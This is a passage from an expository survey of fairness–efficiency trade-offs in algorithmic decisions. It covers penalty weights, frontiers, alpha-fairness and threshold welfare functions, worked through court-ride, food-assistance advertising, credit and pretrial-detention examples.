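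They also warn that evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ tend to produce clusters of nearly identical models with large gaps between them. They instead spaced their values roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A team that tries 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on may wrongly conclude from a poor sample that few compromises exist.

There is some disagreement about whether to use penalties for large neural networks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends them as a way to satisfy constraints approximately, and says they are much more robust in practice than exact methods. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives an example with a target of 70% in which every penalty weight in its trials either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy. The alternative is to adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint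 and lowering it when the model satisfies the constraint by a margin. In the same example, this method reached the target under a wide range of settings. The two positions are compatible if the designer only wants to reduce unfairness, since a fixed penalty is then enough. A designer who has to meet a stated number has good reason to let the weight adjust.

### Rides to court

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example of a penalty weight, applied to free rides to court. People who miss a court date risk a warrant, an arrest and weeks or months in jail, and some miss it because they cannot get there. The paper uses records from the Santa Clara County public defender's office in California to model how an office with a limited budget might choose whom to help.

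To get the most appearances for its money, the office would rank clients by

$$\frac{\text{chance of appearing with a ride} - \text{chance of appearing without one}}{\text{cost of the ride}}$$

and work down the list until the money ran out. This favours people who live near the courthouse. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away than its white residents, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, counting those who got no ride.

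These figures come from a model, not a trial. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends court. The second assumption is generous, since people also miss court for other reasons, and the researchers cite evidence that untargeted rides may not raise average attendance. More realistic effects would change the size of the gap, but probably not its direction as long as the cost depends mainly on distance.

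Their objective subtracts a penalty for unequal spending from the value of the results:

$$\text{utility}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_g \lambda_g \,\bigl|\,\bar c_g(\pi) - \bar c(\pi)\,\bigr|$$

The average spending per person is $\bar c_g$ in group $g$ and $\bar c$ overall. The term $r$ is the value of one client's outcome. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the client appears in court and 0 otherwise. A richer version also adds value for the ride itself and gives more weight to every outcome for clients who often encounter the police, because an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

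In a simulation limited to white and Vietnamese clients, the researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.004. With only two groups, the two deviations from the overall average add up to the gap between the groups. A weight of 0.004 therefore means giving up 0.4 percentage points of the appearance rate, or four appearances per 1,000 clients, to bring the groups' spending one dollar closer. At that rate, the $2.02 gap between $7.40 and $5.38 counts as much as about eight missed appearances per 1,000 clients.

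To find the best rule, the researchers sort clients into types and let $v_{x,k}$ be the probability that a client of type $x$ gets action $k$, such as a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. Expected appearances and expected spending are both sums of these probabilities multiplied by known numbers. The problem would be a linear program, a kind that standard software solves quickly, except that the absolute value in the penalty is not linear. The researchers get round this by adding a variable $w_g$ for each group, with the condition

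$$-w_g \le \bar c_g - \bar c \le w_g,$$

and subtracting $\lambda_g w_g$ in place of the original penalty. A larger $w_g$ only lowers the score, so the best solution shrinks it until it equals the size of the gap.

A problem with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five actions took one or two seconds to solve on ordinary hardware. The speed depends on the form of the penalty. Squaring the gap produces a harder type of problem, and for arbitrary utility functions the researchers proved that finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. When the only choice is between a ride and no ride, the best rule sets a separate cut-off for each group, as the previous section suggests. Here the cut-off applies to the gain per dollar, and a lottery decides among clients exactly on it.

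The penalty narrowed the spending gap but did not close it. In the simulation, the office had $5 per client and gradually learned which clients benefited from help. Under one learning method, spending on Vietnamese clients fell $3.36 short of the average without the penalty and $2.21 short with it. Under another, the penalty reduced the shortfall from $2.19 to $1.21. The same $\lambda$ left one gap nearly twice as large as the other, which is expected because a penalty discourages a gap but does not limit its size.

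Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a simpler invented population to argue against choosing a fairness metric in advance. Two groups of equal size have the same attendance without help, every ride costs the same, and the budget covers a third of the clients, but rides help one group less on average. A policymaker with a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would be dissatisfied with both the rule that maximises appearances and the rule that gives the groups equal numbers of rides. Handing out rides at random also achieves parity, but it produces fewer appearances than the best rule at parity, so it lies below the frontier. Equalising false negative rates (the share of people in each group who get no ride, among those who would have benefited from one) gives a point on the frontier, but that point suits a policymaker with a different $\lambda$, so on this view insisting on a metric means choosing a weight without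 examining it.

An office still has to choose what to equalise. Rides for Vietnamese clients cost more, so equal spending would buy them fewer rides per person. An office that wanted equal numbers of rides would have to spend more on Vietnamese clients than on white clients, and would need a different penalty.

### Advertising for food assistance

*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) measured a frontier using real advertisements. GetCalFresh, an online service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for federal food assistance. It finds applicants mainly through online ads, and in San Diego it costs more to reach Spanish speakers. The study counts a submitted application as an enrolment.

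If the whole daily budget of roughly $400 goes on English ads, GetCalFresh can expect 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking enrolments a day. If it all goes on Spanish ads, the figures are 7 and 13. Each campaign brings in some speakers of the other language, partly because many people are bilingual or share a computer. Koenecke and colleagues assume that a mixed budget gives a proportional mixture of the two results, so with a share $s$ of the budget on Spanish ads:

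$$\text{English-speaking} = 36 - 29s, \qquad \text{Spanish-speaking} = 3 + 10s, \qquad \text{total} = 39 - 19s$$

| Budget on Spanish ads | English-speaking | Spanish-speaking | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30.2 | 5 | 35.2 | 14% |
| about 42% | 24.0 | 7.2 | 31.1 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

The third row is a natural benchmark for demographic parity because 23% of San Diego adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish. Reaching that share means spending about 42% of the budget on Spanish ads, which cuts total enrolments from 39 a day to about 31. At every point on the frontier, moving money from English to Spanish ads loses 29 English-speaking enrolments for every 10 Spanish-speaking ones gained.

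Koenecke and colleagues call this the "high trade-off" case and write that the cost of one Spanish-speaking enrolment would buy six English-speaking ones, but their own endpoints do not support that ratio. They also report that an enrolment through the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign. This is a different comparison because it counts everyone a campaign brings in, whatever their language. On the endpoints, it comes to 39 against 20, or about 2 to 1.

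According to the appendix, the researchers divided enrolments by each campaign's budget, which was $385 a day for the English campaign and $115 for the Spanish one. If the campaigns spent different fractions of their budgets, cost per enrolment would give a different ratio, which might explain some of the difference between 2 and 3.8. The paper does not derive the figure of six. The discrepancy matters because the researchers also asked survey participants to choose between one Spanish-speaking applicant and six English-speaking ones, about twice the ratio that the advertising figures imply.

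The figure of 2.9 is approximate. The campaigns ran for two weeks in 2020, and the all-Spanish endpoint assumes that results would hold at more than three times the Spanish budget the researchers tested. If the most interested people respond first, each early Spanish-speaking enrolment would mean giving up fewer than 2.9 English-speaking ones, and each later one would mean giving up more.

### When a weight works like a switch

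Suppose GetCalFresh decided to count each Spanish-speaking enrolment as worth $w$ English-speaking ones. The score would be

$$(36 - 29s) + w(3 + 10s) = 36 + 3w + (10w - 29)\,s$$

If $w$ is below 2.9, the score falls as $s$ rises, so the best plan is to spend nothing on Spanish ads. If $w$ is above 2.9, the best plan is to spend everything on them, which makes 65% of enrolments Spanish-speaking. A team that raised the weight from 2.8 to 3.0, expecting a small adjustment, would move its entire budget into Spanish ads. Koenecke and colleagues point out that anyone who put a fixed value on each kind of enrolment would likewise always choose one of the extremes, whereas many of their survey participants chose something in between.

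A penalty on the distance from 23% avoids the overshoot, but the best plan still jumps as the weight rises. With a weight of $\lambda$ enrolments per percentage point, the all-English plan scores $39 - 15.3\lambda$, because it is 15.3 points short of the benchmark. Parity scores 31.1 whatever the weight, so it becomes the better plan once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.52. No value of $\lambda$ leads to an intermediate share such as 15%.

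The reason is a dent in the frontier. If $\sigma$ is the Spanish-speaking share in per cent, the total is

$$\text{total} = \frac{447}{10 + 0.19\,\sigma}$$

and this curve bows inwards. The first point of share costs about 0.65 enrolments and the last one before parity about 0.41, so the later steps are cheaper than the early ones. The same plans form a straight line when plotted as English-speaking against Spanish-speaking enrolments. The dent appears only because the penalty measures unfairness as a percentage of a shrinking total.

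Here, too, a shadow price fails as a penalty weight. If GetCalFresh capped the distance from the benchmark at 8 points, the share would be 15%, with about 22% of the budget spent on Spanish ads and 34.8 enrolments a day. The shadow price of that cap is about 0.51 enrolments per point. But with 0.51 as the penalty weight, a share of 15% scores lower than either the all-English plan or parity.

Squaring the distance makes the share respond gradually to the weight. The share starts to rise from 8% when the weight passes about 0.021, reaches 15% at about 0.032 and 20% at about 0.074, and never quite reaches 23%. However, squaring makes the computation harder, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note, and expresses the weight in enrolments per squared percentage point, which few people could judge by intuition.

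Weights also depend on units. The switch comes at 0.52 when enrolments are daily and the share is in percentage points. If GetCalFresh counted enrolments over a 30-day month, the switch would come at about 15.5. If it kept daily enrolments but wrote the share as a fraction between 0 and 1, the switch would come at about 52. These changes of unit make no difference to applicants. The rescaling that Wei and Niethammer recommend makes a weight easier to interpret within one project, but it is based on the highest and lowest values seen in that project's training runs, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in one system does not represent the same priorities as a $\lambda$ of 0.5 in another.

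GetCalFresh did not have to solve these problems because it chose a point on the frontier instead of setting a weight. After seeing the frontier and the survey results, it shifted its ad budget to bring in more Spanish speakers, roughly in line with the 23% benchmark.

### Frontiers in accuracy and frontiers in benefit

A frontier can mislead if it has the wrong quantities on its axes. Many published frontiers plot accuracy against a group fairness metric. Gupta and colleagues took the rules on such a frontier, for accuracy and equal opportunity, and calculated the bank profit and borrower welfare each would produce. They used the German credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applications, with men and women as the groups. Measured by profit and welfare, the rules covered only a small part of the available range, and many were worse than rules that optimised profit and welfare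 directly.

The profit the bank gave up for fairness also depended heavily on how Gupta and colleagues measured fairness. When the aim was to raise the benefit of the worse-off group, separate cut-offs let the bank keep about 98% of its maximum profit. When the aim was zero inequality between men and women, the bank kept less than 75%. A plausible explanation is that the bank and the worse-off group both gain from loans that get repaid, so helping that group costs the bank little, but equality can require the bank to give up loans that would have benefited both sides.

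These percentages would not carry over to a real lender. In the published settings, a default costs the bank only 1% of the loan, far from the four-to-one losses in the earlier examples. The borrower gains 10 from a repaid loan, loses 5 from a default and loses 1 from a wrongful refusal. Gupta and colleagues present such values as illustrations. They recommend looking at the frontier before fixing a constraint, and the contrast between 98% and 75% is still a good reason to do so.

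Their proposal has a political weakness, though. A bank that sees the trade-offs of every option before committing to one can argue for whichever suits it, whereas a cap agreed in advance is harder to bargain down. The frontier is more useful to a regulator that can inspect it independently than to one that relies on the bank's account of it.

Gupta and colleagues also tested rules with an element of chance. Instead of a sharp cut-off, the probability of approval rises gradually with the score $h$:

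$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(h - \gamma)}}$$

An applicant whose score equals $\gamma$ has an even chance. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance rises with the score, and a very large $\beta$ reproduces the ordinary cut-off.

According to this analysis, randomizing decisions helps where the frontier under sharp cut-offs curves inward. If the aim is equality between groups, this happens when the decision maker gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one. If the aim is to help the worse-off group, there must also be a conflict of interest between the decision maker and at least one group. Otherwise, randomizing does not change the frontier.

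The experiments mostly support this. Gupta and colleagues measure how much of the area between the worst and the ideal outcome a set of rules covers. When the aim was equality in the German data and both groups shared one rule, using chance raised coverage from 0.18 to 0.35 on the training data, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on new data. With separate rules for men and women, coverage rose from 0.82 to 0.91 on the training data and from 0.63 to 0.96 on new data. When the aim was to help the worse-off group, using chance made almost no difference. The model was right 98% of the time on its training data but 72% on new data, so a frontier drawn from the training data would give the bank a poor idea of its real options.

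Lotteries can improve on separate cut-offs even though Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rules are cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz allow upper cut-offs, whereas Gupta and colleagues compare their lotteries only with ordinary ones. Wilms and Heitz also assume that equal outcomes have equal value, which is not true in the German data, where the bank's gain varies with the size and length of the loan.

The obvious objection to a lottery is that two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. Gupta and colleagues reply that a sharp cut-off also treats almost identical people differently, and that institutions already use lotteries to break ties. They suggest using lotteries only for cases where the prediction is most uncertain, and they accept that a decision maker would have to explain and justify their use.

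## Welfare functions that set the balance with one number

A penalty weight sets how much a gap between groups counts against a decision rule, so a designer who uses one must first decide which groups to compare and on which fairness metric. A designer who uses a social welfare function instead scores everyone's benefits directly and looks for the decision rule with the highest score. The shape of the function determines how strongly it favors an even distribution.

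The simplest welfare function is the weighted sum that Rosenfeld and Xu use, $W = \sum_i w_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $w_i$ is their welfare weight. A planner can give more weight to people with low incomes or to a particular social group. But the weights don't change with the benefits people receive, which is why a multiplier on Spanish-speaking enrolments worked like a switch in the advertising example. A team that counted one Spanish-speaking enrolment as three English-speaking ones would keep doing so even after Spanish speakers had overtaken English speakers.

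### Weights that fall as people become better off

Alpha-fairness avoids this by tying each person's weight to how much that person already has:

$$W_\alpha = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \neq 1 \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the degree of inequality aversion. A small gain to someone at level $u$ raises the score by $u^{-\alpha}$ times the gain. If one person is half as well off as another, the same small gain therefore counts $2^\alpha$ times as much when it goes to the worse-off person. That is equal weight at $\alpha = 0$, twice the weight at 1, four times at 2 and 32 times at 5. For someone a tenth as well off, the multiple is $10^\alpha$, which is 100 at $\alpha = 2$.

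Three values of $\alpha$ have names of their own. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is total welfare. At $\alpha = 1$ it is highest when the product of everyone's benefits is highest. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. Engineers who share out network capacity call it proportional fairness, because a 10% gain counts the same whoever receives it. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the weight on the worst-off person swamps all the others, and the ranking approaches the maximin criterion:

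$$W = \min_i u_i$$

Economists call the same curve isoelastic utility and use it to describe one person's attitude to risk. In that use, $\alpha$ is the degree of risk aversion, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) mentions.

The Atkinson index, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, turns the same function into a measure of inequality. It starts from the equal-sharing equivalent $\tilde u$, the level that would score as high as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

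$$\tilde u = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, \qquad A = 1 - \frac{\tilde u}{\bar u}$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average benefit. When $\alpha = 1$, the geometric mean replaces the first formula. The index $A$ is the share of the total that a planner with this $\alpha$ would give up to have the rest shared equally. For a fixed population, maximising alpha-fairness is the same as maximising $\bar u(1-A)$, the average benefit reduced to account for inequality.

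### The food-assistance budget again

GetCalFresh's advertising budget shows how the choice of $\alpha$ affects the recommended allocation. The results below are calculated from figures that Koenecke and colleagues published, but are not reported in their paper. Nearly half a million people in San Diego live below the poverty line, so the calculation uses an eligible population of 500,000. It counts everyone outside the 23% who mainly speak Spanish as an English speaker. Under these assumptions, the all-English budget enrols about 9.4 of every 100,000 eligible English speakers a day and 2.6 of every 100,000 eligible Spanish speakers.

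Let each person's benefit be the enrolment rate in that person's group, $e$ for English speakers and $r$ for Spanish speakers. The group sizes cancel, because an enrolment moves the rate of a larger group less but the rate applies to more people. With 29 English-speaking enrolments lost for every 10 Spanish-speaking ones gained, the score stops rising when $29\,e^{-\alpha} = 10\,r^{-\alpha}$, which gives

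$$\frac{e}{r} = 2.9^{1/\alpha}$$

| α | Weight on a gain to someone half as well off | English rate ÷ Spanish rate | Enrolments a day | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.58 | 39 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.58 | 39 | 8% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.90 | 38.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.70 | 34.8 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.24 | 32.6 | 19% |
| No limit | No limit | 1 | 31.1 | 23% |

The best plan stays the same until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.83, because below that value a Spanish-speaking enrolment counts for less than 2.9 English-speaking ones even when the gap between the groups is widest. Above 0.83, the share rises smoothly towards demographic parity but never passes it. At $\alpha = 2$, the first Spanish-speaking enrolment bought with the diverted money counts for almost 13 English-speaking ones. This multiple falls as Spanish speakers catch up, and the best plan diverts money until it reaches 2.9.

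The Atkinson index gives another way to judge whether an $\alpha$ of 2 is reasonable. For the all-English plan the index is about 0.25, so a planner with this $\alpha$ would consider 39 enrolments a day at the present rates equivalent to about 29 at equal rates. Someone unwilling to give up about 10 enrolments a day to equalise the rates has a lower $\alpha$.

Measuring enrolments per day or per month leads to the same plan, because multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number does not change how plans rank. A penalty weight would need rescaling if the unit changed. The plan still depends on the exchange rate of 2.9. If gaining one Spanish-speaking enrolment really meant giving up six English-speaking ones, the ratio that Koenecke and colleagues give in their text, the whole budget would go to English ads until $\alpha$ passed about 1.4.

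### Whom to select when places are limited

Most decision systems approve or refuse people individually instead of adjusting a rate. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, worked out what alpha-fairness recommends when exactly $m$ people can receive something, such as a mortgage or a job interview. Person $i$ has a baseline benefit $b_i$ if refused and $a_i + b_i$ if selected. Selecting that person raises the score by

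$$\Delta_i(\alpha) = \frac{(a_i+b_i)^{1-\alpha} - b_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

or by $\log(a_i+b_i) - \log b_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. The best rule is to rank everyone by $\Delta_i$ and take the top $m$. Suppose one candidate would go from 10 to 16 and another from 5 to 9. At $\alpha = 0$ the first candidate ranks higher, with a gain of 6 against 4. Once $\alpha$ passes about 0.65 the order reverses.

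Chen and colleagues then asked when this rule satisfies the usual group fairness metrics. In their model, a protected group has a lower baseline than everyone else, and the gains from selection are spread evenly over ranges that differ across the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Gains outside the protected group | Gains in the protected group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 | Interviews that are less likely to lead to a job for protected candidates |
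| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | University places for talented but poor applicants |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | Mortgages that can end in eviction |

Raising $\alpha$ raises the protected group's selection rate, and demographic parity holds only at the value where the two groups' rates are equal. With 60% of the population selected, that value is 0.833 in scenario 1. It is lower in scenario 2 because some protected applicants gain more than anybody else, so maximising total welfare already favours them. In both scenarios, proportional fairness ($\alpha = 1$) usually selects a larger share of the protected group than of the other group. Chen and colleagues conclude that parity is often a rather modest demand.

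In Scenario 3, by contrast, a third of the protected group would be harmed by selection, and alpha-fairness never selects someone who would be harmed while others could still gain. As the overall selection rate approaches two thirds, the $\alpha$ needed for parity grows without limit, and above two thirds no value of $\alpha$ achieves parity. A lender required to meet parity would have to make loans that harm protected-group borrowers or refuse good applicants outside the protected group.

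The results for equal opportunity depend on how many people are selected compared with how many are qualified. If the two numbers match, equal opportunity holds only when the rule selects exactly the qualified people in both groups, which is the most accurate rule with no adjustment for fairness. If fewer people are selected than are qualified, equal opportunity usually corresponds to a somewhat smaller $\alpha$ than demographic parity does. In scenario 2, even $\alpha = 0$ gives qualified members of the protected group a better chance of selection than qualified members of the other group. Predictive parity is uninformative when places are scarce, because nearly everyone selected is qualified.

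These findings assume evenly spread gains, a single baseline for each group, a fixed number of places and larger gains for qualified people than for unqualified ones. In the lending example, every applicant gains on average from a loan. Without a fixed number of places, maximising a welfare function that counted only borrowers would mean approving all 200 applicants, which would turn the bank's profit of 35 into a loss of 30. A designer therefore has to limit lending or count the bank's benefit too. An alpha-fair score rises with every person's benefit, so a refusal that frees nothing for anyone else lowers it. This means an alpha-fair rule would never refuse 30 good applicants just to close a gap, as the profit-maximising bank did under demographic parity.

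### Switching criteria at a threshold

Chen and Hooker (2021) survey about twenty such criteria in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* and remark that it is unclear how to interpret $\alpha$ in practice. One alternative keeps both extremes, total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person, with a rule for when to switch from one to the other.

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, had health care in mind. Helping the worst-off patient first seems right to many people until it takes too much from everyone else. For two patients, their function is

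$$W_\Delta = \begin{cases} 2\min\{u_1,u_2\} + \Delta & \text{if } |u_1-u_2| \le \Delta \\ u_1+u_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a hospital can give two patients 10 healthy years each, or give one of them 9 and the other 20. With $\Delta = 5$, the equal option scores 25 and the unequal option scores 29, so the hospital should choose the unequal option. With $\Delta = 12$, the scores are 32 and 30, so it should choose the equal option.

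For $n$ people the function becomes

$$W_\Delta = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^n \max\{u_i - \Delta,\ u_{\min}\}$$

where $u_{\min}$ is the lowest benefit. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives total welfare, and a very large $\Delta$ gives maximin.

Hooker and Williams considered a simpler formula, the total plus a multiple of the lowest benefit, but rejected it because nobody could say what would justify a particular multiple. Their parameter $\Delta$ is in the same units as the benefits, such as healthy years, and is the level of inequality at which efficiency starts to count. They expect people to disagree about its value, and suggest computing the best allocation in typical cases for several values of $\Delta$, asking those affected which allocations they prefer, and then applying the chosen value consistently.

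The function has a serious weakness because, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out, only the lowest level affects the score among people within $\Delta$ of the bottom. With $\Delta = 5$, three people at 3, 7 and 8 score 19, and so do three people all at 3. A planner following the function would therefore have no reason to prevent the people at 7 and 8 from falling to 3. A transfer from rich to poor can also lower the score. If two units move from the richest of three people at 0, 4 and 10 to the middle one, the score falls from 15 to 14. Under alpha-fairness, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one never lowers the score if the recipient ends up no better off than the giver, a property economists call the Pigou–Dalton condition.

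Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a fix in which the planner solves a sequence of problems, first for the worst-off person, then for the second worst-off, and so on, so that every disadvantaged person's welfare level counts. This takes more computation and makes the rule harder to state in a sentence.

Another threshold function works in the opposite order. It adds up benefits while inequality is small and favours the worst-off once inequality is too large, by ignoring any part of a person's benefit that is more than $\Delta$ above the lowest level. On the GetCalFresh figures, the best plan under the Hooker–Williams function switches from the all-English budget to parity when $\Delta$ rises above about 2 enrolments per 100,000 eligible people a day. Under the reverse version, the best plan holds the gap between the groups' rates at exactly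 $\Delta$, as a fairness constraint would, unless the gap was already smaller. A $\Delta$ of 3 gives 34.6 enrolments a day and a Spanish-speaking share of 15%.

### Welfare functions in training

A designer can apply a welfare function to a finished model's predictions or include it in the training objective. Chen and Hooker tried both on the German credit data, with applicants under 35 as the less favoured group. An ordinary model approved 70% of the younger applicants and 82% of the older ones.

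When Chen and Hooker used the finished model's predictions to divide a fixed loan fund, maximising total welfare gave older applicants a larger share of what they had asked for. Proportional fairness brought the age groups closer together but lowered the overall share. When they instead added the welfare score to the training objective with a small weight, only proportional fairness and maximin narrowed the gap in approvals much. With larger weights, every function narrowed it, including plain total welfare, and accuracy fell slightly. Because total welfare has no inequality aversion, the improvement it also produces cannot be due to that, and probably comes from the benefits Chen and Hooker assigned to correct and mistaken decisions. Adding the score to training also requires two numbers, $\alpha$ and the weight on the welfare score, so it is less simple than setting the balance with one.

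More recently, Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train the predictor partly on the quality of the allocation it leads to. In their motivating example, a model underestimates how much a disadvantaged group would gain from a resource. A policy that equalises predicted benefits then gives that group more than its true benefits justify. If the designer corrects the predictions but allocates to maximise total benefit, the advantaged group gets most of the resource. Their method scores a predictor on its accuracy, on the gap in accuracy between groups and on regret, meaning the alpha-fairness lost by acting on predictions instead of the true benefits.

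Wang and Chen apply the alpha formula twice, first to the people within each group and then to the group scores. The second step requires positive scores, but the group scores may not be positive when $\alpha$ is 1 or more, so the method transforms them first. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the result is identical to ordinary alpha-fairness. At other values, the parameter has a different meaning. For example, one group may be half as well off as another of the same size, with everyone within each group equally well off. At $\alpha = 3$, ordinary alpha-fairness counts a gain in the worse-off group $2^3 = 8$ times as much as the same gain in the other, while the two-level version counts it $2^5 = 32$ times as much. Two systems with a reported $\alpha$ of 3 may therefore differ fourfold in the relative weight they give the same people.

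Alpha-fairness is also used in reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards. *$\alpha$-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it as the shared objective for a team of agents that update their behaviour one after another. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) avoids retraining by adding a term at decision time for how much an agent's action would benefit the others.

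Several of these systems also use a generalised Gini function, which sorts benefits from lowest to highest and puts the largest weight on the lowest:

$$W = \sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$$

The weights depend on rank, not on the size of the gap. In the GetCalFresh example, the plan favored by such a function would jump from all-English to parity at some level of the weights, but it would not go past parity.

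*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a designer should compute each party's expected benefit before applying the welfare function. Many earlier systems applied the welfare function to each possible outcome and then averaged the scores. The order matters when chance is involved. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets a single unit, the allocation counts as fair under the paper's method because their expected benefits are equal. It counts as unequal under the earlier method because one person gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

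One of the two parties can be a language model. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a model to maximise $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is a measure of the user's welfare and $L$ is a welfare measure assigned to the model. This is the Nash case, so the score is zero if either quantity is zero, however large the other is.

### What the benefits are measured from

Alpha-fairness has stricter input requirements than a group fairness metric. The designer must put everyone's benefits on one scale, keep them all positive and decide what counts as zero.

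The Nash case ($\alpha = 1$) is a partial exception to the need for a common scale. Converting only one person's benefits from dollars to cents multiplies them by 100, which adds a constant to the score and so does not affect the choice. Chen and Hooker's survey notes that the classic arguments for Nash's solution assume that benefits cannot be compared between people, and calls this a strong assumption. The assumption undermines the explanation of $\alpha$ as a weight on people who are half as well off, since that description requires comparing people's benefits.

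Even small examples can break the requirement that benefits be positive. In Chen and Hooker's training experiment, an applicant who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and as a benefit approaches zero, the score at $\alpha = 1$ falls without limit, so one applicant with a benefit close enough to zero would outweigh all the others. Chen and colleagues say a designer can meet the requirement by adding a constant to everyone's benefit.

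That constant changes the answer. Suppose two analysts both use $\alpha = 2$, and some eligible people in San Diego enrol every day without GetCalFresh, such as through a county office, at the same rate in both groups. If one analyst counts all enrolments and the other counts only those made through GetCalFresh, only the first will add that rate to everyone's benefit.

| Added to both groups' rates (per 100,000 a day) | GetCalFresh enrolments a day | Spanish-speaking share |
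|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 | 15% |
| 2 | 36.0 | 13% |
| 5 | 37.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 39 | 8% |

A higher starting point reduces the relative difference between the groups, so the same $\alpha$ produces less redistribution, and none when 10 is added.

The choice can also bring back the all-or-nothing switch between budgets. Suppose the analyst measures each person's monthly living standard, and an enrolment adds 200 dollars to it. If every eligible person lives on 1,000 dollars, each enrolment raises the score by the same amount, and the all-English budget is best at every $\alpha$. If eligible Spanish speakers live on only 500 dollars, the all-English budget is best up to an $\alpha$ of about 1.7, and above that the whole budget should go to Spanish ads. The response in the earlier table was smooth because the calculation treated a group's enrolment rate as each member's benefit.

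Adding a constant to everyone's benefit also weakens the conclusion that parity is a modest demand. In scenario 1, with baselines of 1 for most people and 0.5 for the protected group, parity corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.84, close to the published value. Adding 1 to everyone's benefit raises that $\alpha$ to about 1.7, well above the value for proportional fairness. The same selection of people can therefore look undemanding or quite strict, depending on a constant that was supposed to be harmless.

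Threshold functions do not have this weakness, because they depend only on differences between people, which stay the same when a constant is added. They are instead sensitive to units, so a $\Delta$ of 5 healthy years becomes 60 if the analyst switches to months.

Defenders of welfare functions can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Chen and Hooker argue that choosing a function obliges a designer to justify the balance between equity and efficiency openly, whereas parity metrics contain no principle for setting it. Parity metrics also rely on an assumption about benefits, and it is cruder because it treats a favourable decision as worth 1 to everybody and a refusal as worth 0. A bank that equalises approval rates is therefore assuming that a loan helps every borrower equally.

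The procedure that Hooker and Williams propose for $\Delta$ would also help with $\alpha$. The baseline matters less if people choose among allocations and the analyst infers the parameter from their choices. The plan with a 15% Spanish-speaking share corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 2 with nothing added and about 3.7 with 5 added, but the plan is the same for applicants either way. But an organisation that reports an $\alpha$ of 2 without its baseline tells applicants almost nothing about how it weights one group's enrolments against the other's.

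## How much is given up in practice

Published estimates of how much is given up for fairness range from a 9% rise in violent crime to a loss too small to detect. The studies behind these two estimates examined different kinds of decision, used different fairness metrics and expressed the loss in different units, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Pretrial release in Broward County

The 9% figure comes from a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who calculated it from the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had collected the records for its investigation of COMPAS. The researchers trained their own risk model on every recorded feature except race. Given one defendant who was arrested for a violent crime within two years and one who was not, their model scored the first higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

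The researchers then looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants and satisfying a given fairness constraint. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares each constrained rule with this one.

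| Constraint | Detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Every rule detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, 51 of those 300 are low-risk, meaning here that the unconstrained rule would have released them. The court releases 51 higher-risk people in their place.

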